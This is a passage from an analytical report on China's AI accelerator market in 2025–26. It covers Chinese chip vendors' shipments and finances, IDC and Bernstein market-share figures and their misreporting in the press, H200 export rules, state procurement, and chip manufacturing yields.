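Most of this growth came from the Siyuan 590. TSMC had made its predecessor, the Siyuan 290, for Cambricon. SMIC makes the 590 on its 7-nanometre N+2 process, and the chip reportedly entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). Cambricon's revenue rose sharply in the following quarter.

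The two processes are of the same generation, so the new chip couldn't gain much from smaller transistors. TrendForce puts its advantage over the 290 at only 15% to 20%, from more computing units and better memory. The larger change is in memory, which grew from 32 gigabytes on the 290 to 80 on the 590, according to Tech Buzz China Insider, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A language model has to fit in the memory of the cards that run it, so a customer needs far fewer 590s than 290s for a given model.

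Cambricon has not published full specifications for the 590, and outside estimates of its speed differ. Wccftech gives the chip a score of 4,493 on the measure used in the US export rules, or 90% of the A100's 4,992. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 281 trillion operations a second. TrendForce, citing the magazine Business Today, puts the 590's speed at roughly 80% of the A100's, which would be 250 trillion. Either figure is well above the H20's 148 trillion. But the 590's memory is slower than the H20's, which has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The 590's bandwidth is lower even than the A100's, which is 2.04 terabytes a second according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on arithmetic methods for Huawei's chips.

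A rough calculation shows how this affects inference. A model with 70 billion stored numbers, at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes and fits on one card of either type. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

- To process a prompt, the card performs about two operations per stored number for each token, or 140 billion operations. At its full theoretical speed with 16-bit arithmetic, the H20 could process about 1,060 tokens a second and the Siyuan 590 between 1,790 and 2,000.
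- To generate an answer for one user, the card has to read all 70 gigabytes for each new token. The H20 can do this 57 times a second, and the 590 fewer than 29 times.

The 590 would therefore take in a long document faster than the H20 but write the summary at about half the H20's speed. Real systems serve many users at once, and reading the model from memory once can produce a token for each of them, which reduces the H20's advantage. Real programs also fall short of these theoretical speeds, probably by more on Cambricon's chips, because programmers have had less time to tune software for them. Rasgon's remark that some Chinese products already outperformed the H20 is true of theoretical arithmetic speed but much less certain for complete inference jobs.

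Buyers seem to have chosen the 590 for practical reasons. Tech Buzz China Insider describes it as cheaper than the A100, easy to install and, above all, available. It works best in groups of 1,000 to 3,000 cards, which is enough for a commercial inference service but small for training a leading model. Supply was still limited, because reportedly only about one in five chips was usable and Cambricon had to compete for N+2 capacity with Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and several of the start-ups.

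### IDC's count for 2025

Cambricon had a good year, which gave it about 3% of the accelerators shipped in China. The table shows IDC's figures for 2025, which Reuters obtained and Khaleej Times also published in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). For Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, the article gives only shares of the Chinese vendors' 1.65 million cards, so their card counts and shares of the whole market are calculated from those, using a market total of about 4.01 million cards. Hygon's 5%, for example, is about 83,000 cards, or 2.1% of the market.

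| Vendor | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese vendors' cards | Share of whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | – | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 20% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 16% | 6.6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | – | 4.0% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% | 2.9% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | 2.9% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 5% | 2.1% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% | 1.6% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% | 1.2% |
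| Other Chinese vendors | about 140,000 | 9% | 3.6% |

The last row is the total minus the named companies, and presumably includes Enflame, Moore Threads and Biren. The companies in that row together shipped more cards than Cambricon. AMD, despite the restriction on its MI308, shipped more than any Chinese vendor except Huawei and T-Head. Some accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, give T-Head 256,000 cards, but this is probably a misprint with two digits swapped.

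IDC's figure for Cambricon is within about 1% of the 117,436 units in the company's own accounts. This is good evidence that IDC's count is accurate for at least one vendor, although the company's figure may include a few small chips for devices outside data centres. The smaller vendors' figures are less precise. A share rounded to 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so Iluvatar CoreX may have shipped between 41,000 and 58,000 cards.

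IDC's figure of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is harder to explain. Estimates of the H20's price usually range from $12,000 to $15,000, so the $4.6 billion sold in the quarter to April would be 300,000 to 400,000 cards. Nvidia then sold almost no H20s for the rest of the year, so most of the 2.2 million must be other cards, most likely weaker models that needed no licence. Nvidia did keep selling other products in China, where its total revenue, including gaming cards, fell from about $5.5 billion in the quarter to April to $2.8 billion in the next. IDC may also have counted cards that server makers had in stock or that arrived through other countries.

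If many of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were modest ones, its 55% of units overstates its share of the computing power China added in 2025. The 55% also combines several months of normal H20 sales with a much weaker rest of the year, so Nvidia's share at the end of 2025, before any H200s could arrive, was probably well below that.

### T-Head and Kunlunxin

T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards as Cambricon and did not have to compete for most of its orders. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Some of that money had to go on accelerators, and Alibaba could decide how many T-Head would supply.

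A cloud company can also adopt a new chip more easily than most buyers can. Its engineers adapt a popular model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, to the chip once. The company then sells access to the model by the token, and its customers have little reason to care which chip runs it. T-Head therefore didn't have to persuade thousands of programmers to leave CUDA. When the H20 became unavailable, Alibaba had a replacement that its own staff already knew how to use.

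T-Head first called its card the PPU, for parallel processing unit, and later sold it as the Zhenwu 810E. The state broadcaster CCTV showed some of its specifications in September 2025. The card has 96 gigabytes of HBM2e memory, the same amount as the H20, and exchanges data with other cards at 700 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H20 and 400 for the A800, according to the electronics site EEFocus. It draws 400 watts, according to 21CTO's *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*.

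Tom's Hardware lists the memory speed of T-Head's card as 700 gigabytes a second, but this appears to be the card-to-card speed, mislabeled. Nvidia's A800 gets about 2 terabytes a second from a smaller amount of the same type of memory, so T-Head's card is probably much better at generating answers than the lower figure suggests.

CCTV's report, about a data centre of the telecom company China Unicom in Xining, in western China, gives a rare view of T-Head's business outside Alibaba. The centre had contracts for 22,832 Chinese accelerators, of which 16,384, or 72%, were T-Head cards supplied through Alibaba Cloud. These cards provided only 54% of the site's computing power, or 1,945 of 3,579 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Each T-Head card contributed about 119 trillion operations a second, roughly half as much as each of the site's MetaX cards and less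 than an H20.

Even if T-Head delivered the whole Xining order in 2025, that order would make up only 6% of the 265,000 cards. Alibaba's own data centres must have taken most of the rest, although many of their users were Alibaba Cloud customers. This arrangement makes T-Head's position secure as long as Alibaba keeps expanding, but it is weaker evidence that other companies buying hardware outright would choose T-Head's card over Cambricon's or Huawei's.

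Kunlunxin had the same kind of support from Baidu but a more visible business with other customers. Its main product in 2025 was the P800, with the newer M100 and M300 due in 2026 and 2027. In April Baidu said it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, about a quarter of the cards IDC counted for Kunlunxin that year. The company's best-known outside success came in August, when China Mobile, the country's largest telecom operator, bought servers for inference. Suppliers offering Kunlunxin-based machines won most of the orders reserved for chips with CUDA-like software, which press reports valued at more than a billion yuan for those suppliers.

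China Mobile divided the tender in a way that helped Kunlunxin. It bought Huawei-based servers separately, so only the other Chinese vendors competed in the CUDA-like category. Kunlunxin's software for translating CUDA programs had been a convenience for customers, but now it determined which part of a large state order the company could compete for.

According to reports in December 2025, Kunlunxin's revenue was about 2 billion yuan in 2024 and was expected to reach 3.5 billion in 2025, including sales to Baidu. The 2025 forecast works out to about 30,000 yuan for each of the 116,000 cards IDC counted. IDC counted about as many cards for Cambricon, but Cambricon's revenue was nearly twice as high, at about 55,000 yuan per card. Some of the difference may be due to the terms on which Kunlunxin supplied Baidu, its parent.

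Kunlunxin publishes few of the P800's specifications. The usual estimate of its speed is 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would put it ahead of the Siyuan 590. Baidu said that one server with eight P800s could run DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so each card must have at least 84 gigabytes of memory. The table compares the P800 with the other cards and with Hygon's K100-AI. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on measuring usable computing power, collected the public figures for the K100-AI.

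| Card | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 250–281 (estimates) | 80 | below 2.0 |
| T-Head PPU | about 119 (from the Xining data) | 96 | not published |
| Kunlunxin P800 | about 345 (estimate) | at least 84 | not published |
| Hygon K100-AI | 192 | 64 | 0.9–1.2 |

T-Head's chip apparently had the slowest computing speed of the five, but T-Head still outsold the other three Chinese companies in the table. In 2025, having a parent with a large cloud business mattered more for sales than having the fastest chip.

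### Hygon and the failed merger with Sugon

Hygon, which had no parent that ran a cloud service, planned for half of 2025 to combine with Sugon, one of the main users of its chips. Sugon builds servers and supercomputers, many with Hygon processors, and was Hygon's largest shareholder, with about 28%. On 25 May the two announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon by giving Sugon's shareholders new Hygon shares. They later set the rate at 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share, which valued Sugon at about 116 billion yuan, or $16 billion.

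The merger would have put processors, DCUs, servers and cooling systems in one company. Hygon could then have designed its accelerators together with the machines that hold them, as Huawei does, and sold complete systems to government agencies and computing centres. It would also have controlled Sugon, a large buyer of DCUs. Sugon would have been a less valuable buyer than Alibaba is to T-Head, though, because it has to find customers for its servers, while Alibaba uses most of its cards itself.

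On 9 December the companies called off the merger, citing its size, the number of parties and the large changes in the market since they had begun planning. Those changes included share prices. Investors had pushed up Chinese chip stocks during the summer and autumn, and Hygon's shares had risen far above the 143.46 yuan used to set the merger terms. Sugon remained a shareholder and customer of Hygon, so Hygon missed out on closer ties to its sales channel but probably lost few orders.

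Hygon was financially strong without the merger. Its 2025 dividends were 557 million yuan, or 21.88% of net profit, according to 海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the company's annual report. That implies a net profit of about 2.54 billion yuan, nearly a quarter more than Cambricon's. Its revenue was about 14.4 billion yuan, more than twice Cambricon's, although IDC counted fewer accelerators for it. Hygon reports its server processors and DCUs as a single product line, so its accounts don't show how much of that revenue came from accelerators.

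The K100-AI is also a weaker card for language models than the Siyuan 590. It has less memory, at 64 gigabytes, and published figures for its bandwidth range from 896 to 1,200 gigabytes a second, less than a third of the H20's. At one card's bandwidth, the model in the earlier example could generate at most 13 to 17 tokens a second per user. Because the model takes up 70 gigabytes, it would have to be split across two cards, which would raise the speed somewhat but double the cost. Hygon's advantages were its CUDA-like software and a sales force that already sold processors to the same agencies and banks.

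### The start-ups go to the stock market

Four of the GPU start-ups listed their shares within five weeks in the winter of 2025–26, two in Shanghai and two in Hong Kong. The prospectuses they had to publish gave the first detailed account of how little most of them had sold.

| Company | Listing | Money raised | Revenue in 2024 (million yuan) | Revenue in first half of 2025 (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
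| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | 438 | 702 |
| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | 743 | 915 |
| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | 337 | 59 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | 540 | 324 |

The four companies together took in 2.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 70% of Cambricon's revenue alone. The group's leaders, MetaX and Moore Threads, had still grown fast since 2022, when MetaX's sales were less than 500,000 yuan and Moore Threads' were 46 million. Biren's poor first half may be partly due to timing, since large deliveries late in the year can make up most of a small chipmaker's revenue, as they did for Cambricon in 2024.

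Investors paid little attention to the size of these sales. In Shanghai, Moore Threads' shares closed their first day at more than five times the issue price, and MetaX's at nearly eight times. In Hong Kong, Biren rose by about three-quarters and Iluvatar CoreX by less than a tenth. The Shanghai prices owed much to enthusiasm for a Chinese Nvidia and to the small number of shares on offer. The listings still raised useful money for companies that were making large losses. Moore Threads lost 1.02 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.51 billion, according to GMT8 Press' *Revenue surged by 243.37%! Moore Thread's performance report for the year 2025* (2026). Its loss was 37% smaller than in 2024.

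Moore Threads and MetaX had both become mainly sellers of AI accelerators. Moore Threads made GPUs for games and design work before it had much success in data centres, but about 95% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from AI computing products. MetaX depended almost entirely on one accelerator, the C500.

The prospectuses also raise doubts about IDC's figures for the smallest vendors. MetaX said it had sold just over 25,000 GPUs in total by March 2025. Its revenue over that period was about 1.1 billion yuan, or roughly 45,000 yuan per GPU. IDC's count implies that MetaX shipped some 66,000 cards in 2025 alone, when its revenue was about 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly 25,000 yuan per card. Either MetaX's average price fell by nearly half, perhaps because it sold more of its cheaper inference cards, or IDC's figure is too high.

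Iluvatar CoreX reported shipping about 15,700 accelerators in the first half of 2025, so it would have needed to ship more than twice as many in the second half to reach IDC's total of about 50,000. That is possible, since demand for Chinese chips was rising quickly that year, but IDC's figures may not match every company's accounts as they do Cambricon's.

Two more vendors applied to go public in January 2026. Kunlunxin filed confidentially in Hong Kong on 1 January, and Baidu said it would remain a subsidiary. Enflame applied in Shanghai later that month. Its prospectus showed revenue of 722 million yuan in 2024 and 540 million in the first nine months of 2025, with about 72% of the nine-month figure coming from Tencent. Enflame therefore depends on one buyer even more than Cambricon does, though Tencent is also a major shareholder and needs accelerators for its cloud business.

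## December 2025: the forecast of 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia

Bernstein expected Huawei to take about 50% of the money spent on AI accelerators in China in 2026, and Nvidia about 8%. TMTPost reported the forecast on 5 December 2025. By Bernstein's estimates of the leading vendors' sales in dollars, Cambricon and Hygon would each sell about as much in China as Nvidia, and AMD would sell about 50% more than Nvidia.

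### Sales by vendor

The shares in the table come from treating Huawei's $12.1 billion as exactly 50%, which makes the whole market $24.2 billion.

| Vendor | Forecast sales in 2026 ($ billion) | Share of market |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 12.1 | 50% |
| AMD | 3.0 | 12% |
| Cambricon | 2.1 | 9% |
| Hygon with Sugon | 2.0 | 8% |
| Nvidia | 2.0 | 8% |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 1.2 | 5% |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 0.7 | 3% |
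| Vendors not named | about 1.1 | about 4% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the named vendors, and it is sensitive to rounding. If Huawei's share were 49.5% or 50.5%, the remainder would be $1.3 billion or $0.9 billion. Another part of Bernstein's forecast implies a similar remainder. According to a summary by the forum user gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Bernstein expected Chinese companies to supply $19 billion of AI chips in 2026. The five Chinese vendors in the table account for $18.1 billion of that, leaving $0.9 billion for MetaX, Moore Threads, Enflame, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and any others. MetaX and Moore Threads alone had revenue of about $430 million in 2025, so Bernstein did not expect the start-ups to grow very fast as a group.

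In the forecast, Chinese vendors other than Huawei would together sell about $7 billion, or 29% of the market. Cambricon and Hygon would account for nearly three-fifths of those sales. Both figures call for some caution.

The $2.1 billion forecast for Cambricon is more than twice its 2025 revenue of about $900 million. At its average 2025 revenue of $7,700 per unit, Cambricon would have to sell about 270,000 chips and cards, compared with 117,436 in 2025. It could also reach $2.1 billion by selling more expensive chips, but either way it would need much more production from SMIC.

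Hygon's $2.0 billion includes Sugon because the forecast came out four days before the two companies called off their merger. Hygon's total revenue in 2025, including its ordinary server processors, was also about $2.0 billion. Bernstein may therefore have included some of Sugon's server revenue, so 8% is best read as an upper limit for Hygon's own accelerators.

Alibaba's figure of $1.2 billion depends on how an analyst prices chips that Alibaba supplies to itself, and that choice could explain the gap between third and sixth place in the table. T-Head shipped 265,000 cards in 2025, by IDC's count. If it shipped only that many in 2026, $1.2 billion would be about $4,500 a card. At Cambricon's average of $7,700, the same cards would be worth $2.0 billion, and T-Head would be level with Cambricon and Hygon.

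### What Bernstein assumed about Washington and Beijing

Bernstein had made an earlier forecast in July 2025, just after the US government promised Nvidia licences for the H20 (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025, *China AI*). Before the April ban, Bernstein had expected Chinese demand for AI chips to reach $39.5 billion in 2025, with Chinese vendors supplying 37%. It estimated that the ban would cost Nvidia $16.8 billion in H20 sales. After the reversal, it assumed Nvidia could recover $10.5 billion of this, since the company would have only about four months to restart production and sell the chips. It added $2.8 billion for the B30, a weaker Nvidia chip at about half the price, which it expected to ship from September.

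These sales depended on Beijing as well as Washington, and Beijing told companies not to buy. It had to persuade only a few of them, because ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had accounted for more than 80% of Chinese demand for the H20 in 2024, by Lin and colleagues' estimate.

The December forecast of $2.0 billion for Nvidia in all of 2026 makes sense only if both governments kept most of its products out, since Nvidia earned more than twice that from H20s in the quarter before the ban. Bernstein's *中国半导体* (2026), an outlook published on 7 January, described the Chinese authorities as increasingly ready to restrict American chips, partly because they had more confidence in domestic ones. Bernstein also expected China's capacity to make advanced chips to begin growing exponentially. It recommended the shares of both Cambricon and Hygon, but preferred Cambricon.

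AMD fits this pattern less well. In its July report, Bernstein had put AMD's 2025 sales in China at around $1 billion, and it now forecast $3.0 billion for 2026. It presumably expected AMD to keep its US licences and to meet less resistance from Beijing than Nvidia had. AMD's forecast share of 12% was the largest after Huawei's, but a policy decision in Washington or Beijing could eliminate it.

Within days, Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of the H200, with a 25% fee payable to the US government. TrendForce (2025) judged the H200 better than any Chinese chip and expected cloud companies and server makers to buy it aggressively if both governments let them. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 of them at an assumed price of $25,000 each, it would have added $5 billion to its sales and to the market, raising its share from 8% to 24% and reducing Huawei's from 50% to 41%. The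 forecast of 8% therefore depended largely on the assumption that few H200s would reach China. That assumption looked correct by the middle of 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders for the chip but had not shipped any.

### Why Nvidia's share for 2025 is given as both 54% and 40%

Accounts of the forecast differ on Nvidia's starting share. TMTPost puts it at 54% in 2025, while an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), cites a Bernstein estimate of about 40%, with Huawei roughly level.

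The 54% can be reconstructed from the July report:

- Chinese vendors would sell 37% of $39.5 billion, or $14.6 billion, plus $1.5 billion of extra sales because of the H20 ban. That makes $16.1 billion.
- AMD would sell about $1 billion.
- Bernstein put total supply at $37 billion, so Nvidia would have the remaining $19.9 billion, which is 54%.

The 40% fits the later forecast. In gotodistance's summary, Chinese vendors' 2025 sales are again $16 billion but now make up 58% of the market, which implies a market of about $27.6 billion. 40% of that is $11 billion. Bernstein's estimate for Chinese vendors had barely changed, while its estimate for Nvidia had fallen by about $9 billion, a little less than the H20 sales it had expected Nvidia to recover. The most likely explanation is that Bernstein revised its figures when those sales did not happen, and that TMTPost combined the new forecast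 for 2026 with the old one for 2025.

Bernstein's old figure of 54% is close to IDC's 55% for 2025 only by coincidence. IDC's figure is a share of cards, while Bernstein's was a share of revenue that included billions of dollars in sales Nvidia never made.

In the revised figures, Bernstein also expected the market to shrink, from $27.6 billion in 2025 to about $24 billion in 2026. Nvidia would lose about $9 billion of sales. Chinese vendors would gain only $3 billion, a rise of 19%, but their share would jump from 58% to 79%, mostly because Nvidia would sell less.

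Huawei's growth would be especially modest. If its sales matched Nvidia's in 2025, they were about $11 billion, and Bernstein's forecast of $12.1 billion for 2026 would be an increase of only a tenth. Huawei itself expected a much steeper rise, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein may have reached a higher figure for 2025 by using higher prices for Huawei's chips, or by including chips that Huawei installed in its own cloud.

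Buyers in this market wanted far more chips than vendors could supply. Bernstein estimated demand at $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027, according to Diakov on the website AIgazine. It expected shortages to last through 2027 and Chinese supply to exceed demand in 2028, at $91 billion against $88 billion. A vendor's share in 2026 would therefore depend more on how many chips it could get made than on which chip customers preferred.

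### Why Chinese vendors' share is given as both 56% and about 80%

KrASIA, republishing a Nikkei Asia article, reports that Bernstein forecast a market share of about 80% for Chinese vendors, which agrees with the 79% from the dollar figures. The 56% is from TrendForce's June 2026 forecast, which Deng reported, and excludes chips that internet companies design for themselves. It cannot be combined with Bernstein's 50% for Huawei, because that would leave only 6% for all other Chinese vendors, and Bernstein forecast 9% for Cambricon alone.

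Adding TrendForce's 23% for in-house chips brings its Chinese total to 79%, the same as Bernstein's, but the two firms divide that total differently. Bernstein gives Alibaba and Baidu together only 8%, about a third of TrendForce's in-house category. TrendForce may include chips from other internet companies, or it may give more weight to the number of chips than to their price.

In July, Bernstein projected that China would be about 55% self-sufficient in AI chips by 2027, meaning that Chinese supply would equal about 55% of what Chinese buyers want, including chips they cannot get. The later forecast gives almost the same result, since $39 billion of supply in 2027 would cover 57% of $69 billion in demand. During a shortage, Chinese chipmakers' share of sales is higher than their share of demand because sales exclude unmet orders.

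Some articles confuse the two measures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* says domestic suppliers can satisfy around 80% of local demand, but Bernstein's figures do not support that for 2026. Even if demand had stayed at its 2025 level of $37 billion, $19 billion of Chinese chips would have covered only about half of it.

### How the forecast turned into a fact

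The first reports in December described the numbers as predictions, but most left out the dollar figures. In *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, Zuhair reported Huawei's predicted 50% share and the surplus expected in 2028, taking Bernstein's analysis from a post by the social media account Jukan. Without each vendor's sales, readers could not tell that the percentages were shares of sales in dollars, or that Bernstein expected the market to shrink.

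In January 2026, Nikkei attributed the 8% forecast to Chinese media that had cited Bernstein. Tom's Hardware then cited Nikkei, writing in one paragraph that Nvidia's share could drop to 8% "in the coming years" and in another that analysts expected this to happen in 2026. Its later article on Huawei's revenue repeated the vaguer timing and said that Bernstein had made the estimate "earlier this year".

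Headlines sometimes went further than the estimates. In January, DIGITIMES published an article by Li under the headline *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, although the comparison rested on Bernstein's estimates. Huawei expected its AI chip sales to grow by at least 60% in 2026, but Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* put the company's share of the Chinese market at 60%, probably because the writer mistook the growth rate for a market share.

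In June, the Associated Press made clear that the 8% was a forecast, writing that Bernstein "has predicted" it, and kept it separate from the 40% estimate for 2025. MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*, which drew on the AP's reporting, called the 8% a "specific, citable benchmark" and described it as the level Nvidia would reach by the end of 2026. Bernstein's sales figures cover the whole year, so Nvidia could have well over 8% in the first half, sell almost nothing in the second, and still match the forecast.

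By the end of July, some publications had started to present the forecast as fact. Park (2026), in *The Great Decoupling*, calls 8% a projection in the opening paragraph but writes in the closing one that Nvidia "retains a residual 8% share". Park also gives Nvidia's 2024 share as 39%, whereas Bernstein's figure for that year is 66%. *2026 Global GPU Chip Landscape*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, doesn't call the figure a forecast at all and says that Nvidia's share "fell to about 8%" in 2026.

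The change was easy to miss because much of the news was consistent with the forecast. Huang was saying that Nvidia's share had dropped to zero, which made 8% sound cautious, and Huawei's revenue target matched Bernstein's estimate almost exactly. The press, including 凤凰网, did not report IDC's much higher figure for the first half of 2026 until October.

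## January to September 2026: state purchasing, factories and memory

In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but by the end of June Nvidia had officially shipped none there. Beijing was discouraging imports and steering public money towards domestic chips. Chinese vendors could therefore sell nearly everything they made. Their market shares depended mainly on how much factory capacity and memory each could get, and Huawei probably got the most of both.

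### Why the H200 did not bring Nvidia back

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule from 15 January. BIS had normally refused export licence applications for such chips, but would now judge each on its merits. The new policy applies to chips that score below 21,000 on the US measure of arithmetic speed and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

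An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sales must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips of the same or a better class for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can be at most half of what American customers have received. If they have received a million H200s, China can have 500,000.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.
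- The Chinese buyer must screen the customers who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the chips must therefore enter the United States first, which charges a 25% tariff on advanced chips intended for foreign customers. Trump had described the payment as 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Washington probably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

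These conditions were burdensome but still allowed large sales. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But they also needed consent from Beijing, which signalled in January that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). Nvidia made no official shipments to China in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. This was therefore largely the result of Beijing's policy.

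In May, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. He said local chip companies were doing well because Nvidia had "evacuated" the market, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. He blamed American export controls, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) also reports. The controls explain how the Chinese companies got their opening, but by May Washington had been accepting H200 applications for four months. An Associated Press report that ABC News published in June gives more weight to timing, noting that Beijing had already switched to promoting domestic chips when Huang won his reprieve.

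Some H200s did arrive later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was more than Bernstein had forecast for Nvidia in the whole of 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

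On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more. She didn't say why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That is more than a third as many cards as all Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, so Beijing could change the market shares considerably by letting them in.

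There was no sign of that by early December. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, but the state-backed newspaper Global Times warned readers not to expect looser American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The US government put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist the day he returned. Huang still defended licensed sales and argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

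### Purchasing rules

Chinese government offices and state-owned companies buy much of their computing equipment from lists of approved products. Since 2023 one such list has covered operating systems and processors, including Hygon's server processors. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI chips to a list of approved suppliers for the first time, including chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Tom's Hardware reported that domestic AI chips have also been added to a "secure and reliable" procurement list.

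Approval makes a chip easier for officials to buy but doesn't guarantee orders. It probably matters more to Cambricon than to Huawei, which already had a large business with the state. Cambricon depended on a few big customers in 2025, and selling to government offices and state companies could reduce that dependence. Hygon already sells processors to many of these buyers, so approval would help its DCUs too, but it isn't clear that they have received it.

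A much larger source of demand is a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years. Domestic companies are to supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune republished. The plan averages nearly $59 billion a year, part of which would go on buildings, power supplies and networks. If a third went on accelerators, and the 80% minimum applied to accelerators specifically, Chinese vendors would get at least $16 billion of the roughly $20 billion spent on them each year.

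The 80% may not apply to accelerators alone, since "core technologies" could also include processors, memory and network equipment. A data centre might then meet the target even if more than 20% of its accelerators were foreign. Chinese chips already had close to 80% of the market in TrendForce's forecast for 2026, so the requirement would do less to raise their share than to keep it from falling if Nvidia's chips became available again.

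### What 60 executives planned to buy

Private companies were also shifting toward domestic products, though more slowly. Gao reported in July that 60 executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence said they spent 30% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products and planned to raise this to 46% over the next 12 months.

A sample of 60 executives can show a broad change but not a precise market share. In the same sample, 80% were spending more than planned on infrastructure. If the sample were random, the margin of error on that figure would be about 10 percentage points either way. The margin for the budget shares depends on how much the companies differ. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be about 6 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a rise of 16 points.

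The sample mostly left out internet companies, so even a larger one with the same gap would not represent the whole market. An average across executives may also give a retailer with a few dozen cards the same weight as a bank with thousands. This probably explains why the 30% is so far below Chinese vendors' share in other sources. IDC put that share at 41% of cards in 2025, and TrendForce put it at 66% of the AI server market, including in-house chips.

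The executives also planned to spend 54% of their budgets on foreign products, though Nvidia had officially shipped nothing new to China for months. Some may have expected the H200 to arrive, or planned to buy weaker Nvidia cards or existing stock. If they couldn't get these, they would have to buy more Chinese chips than planned or leave the money unspent. The survey report named Hygon and Huawei as likely winners. Hygon's CUDA-like software would make it a natural choice for companies with existing Nvidia programs.

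### From wafer to working chip

Chinese vendors couldn't easily make more chips to meet this demand. A foundry makes many computing dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, then tests them and discards those with serious defects. A packaging plant joins the good dies to memory. The number of finished accelerators therefore depends on how many wafers a vendor gets, how many dies on each wafer work, and how much memory is available.

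SMIC has to work without machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and its older machines need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each pass takes machine time and can introduce errors, so the factory produces fewer wafers at a higher cost. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from going beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

Defects reduce output further, and they affect large dies most. If they fall evenly across the wafer, a common approximation is

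share of working dies = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area).

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. If a wafer had one serious defect for every four square centimetres, about 19% of the larger dies and 37% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so it would yield about 15 working large dies or 53 working small ones. The smaller dies would provide about twice as much usable silicon per wafer, which is the likely reason Huawei chose them.

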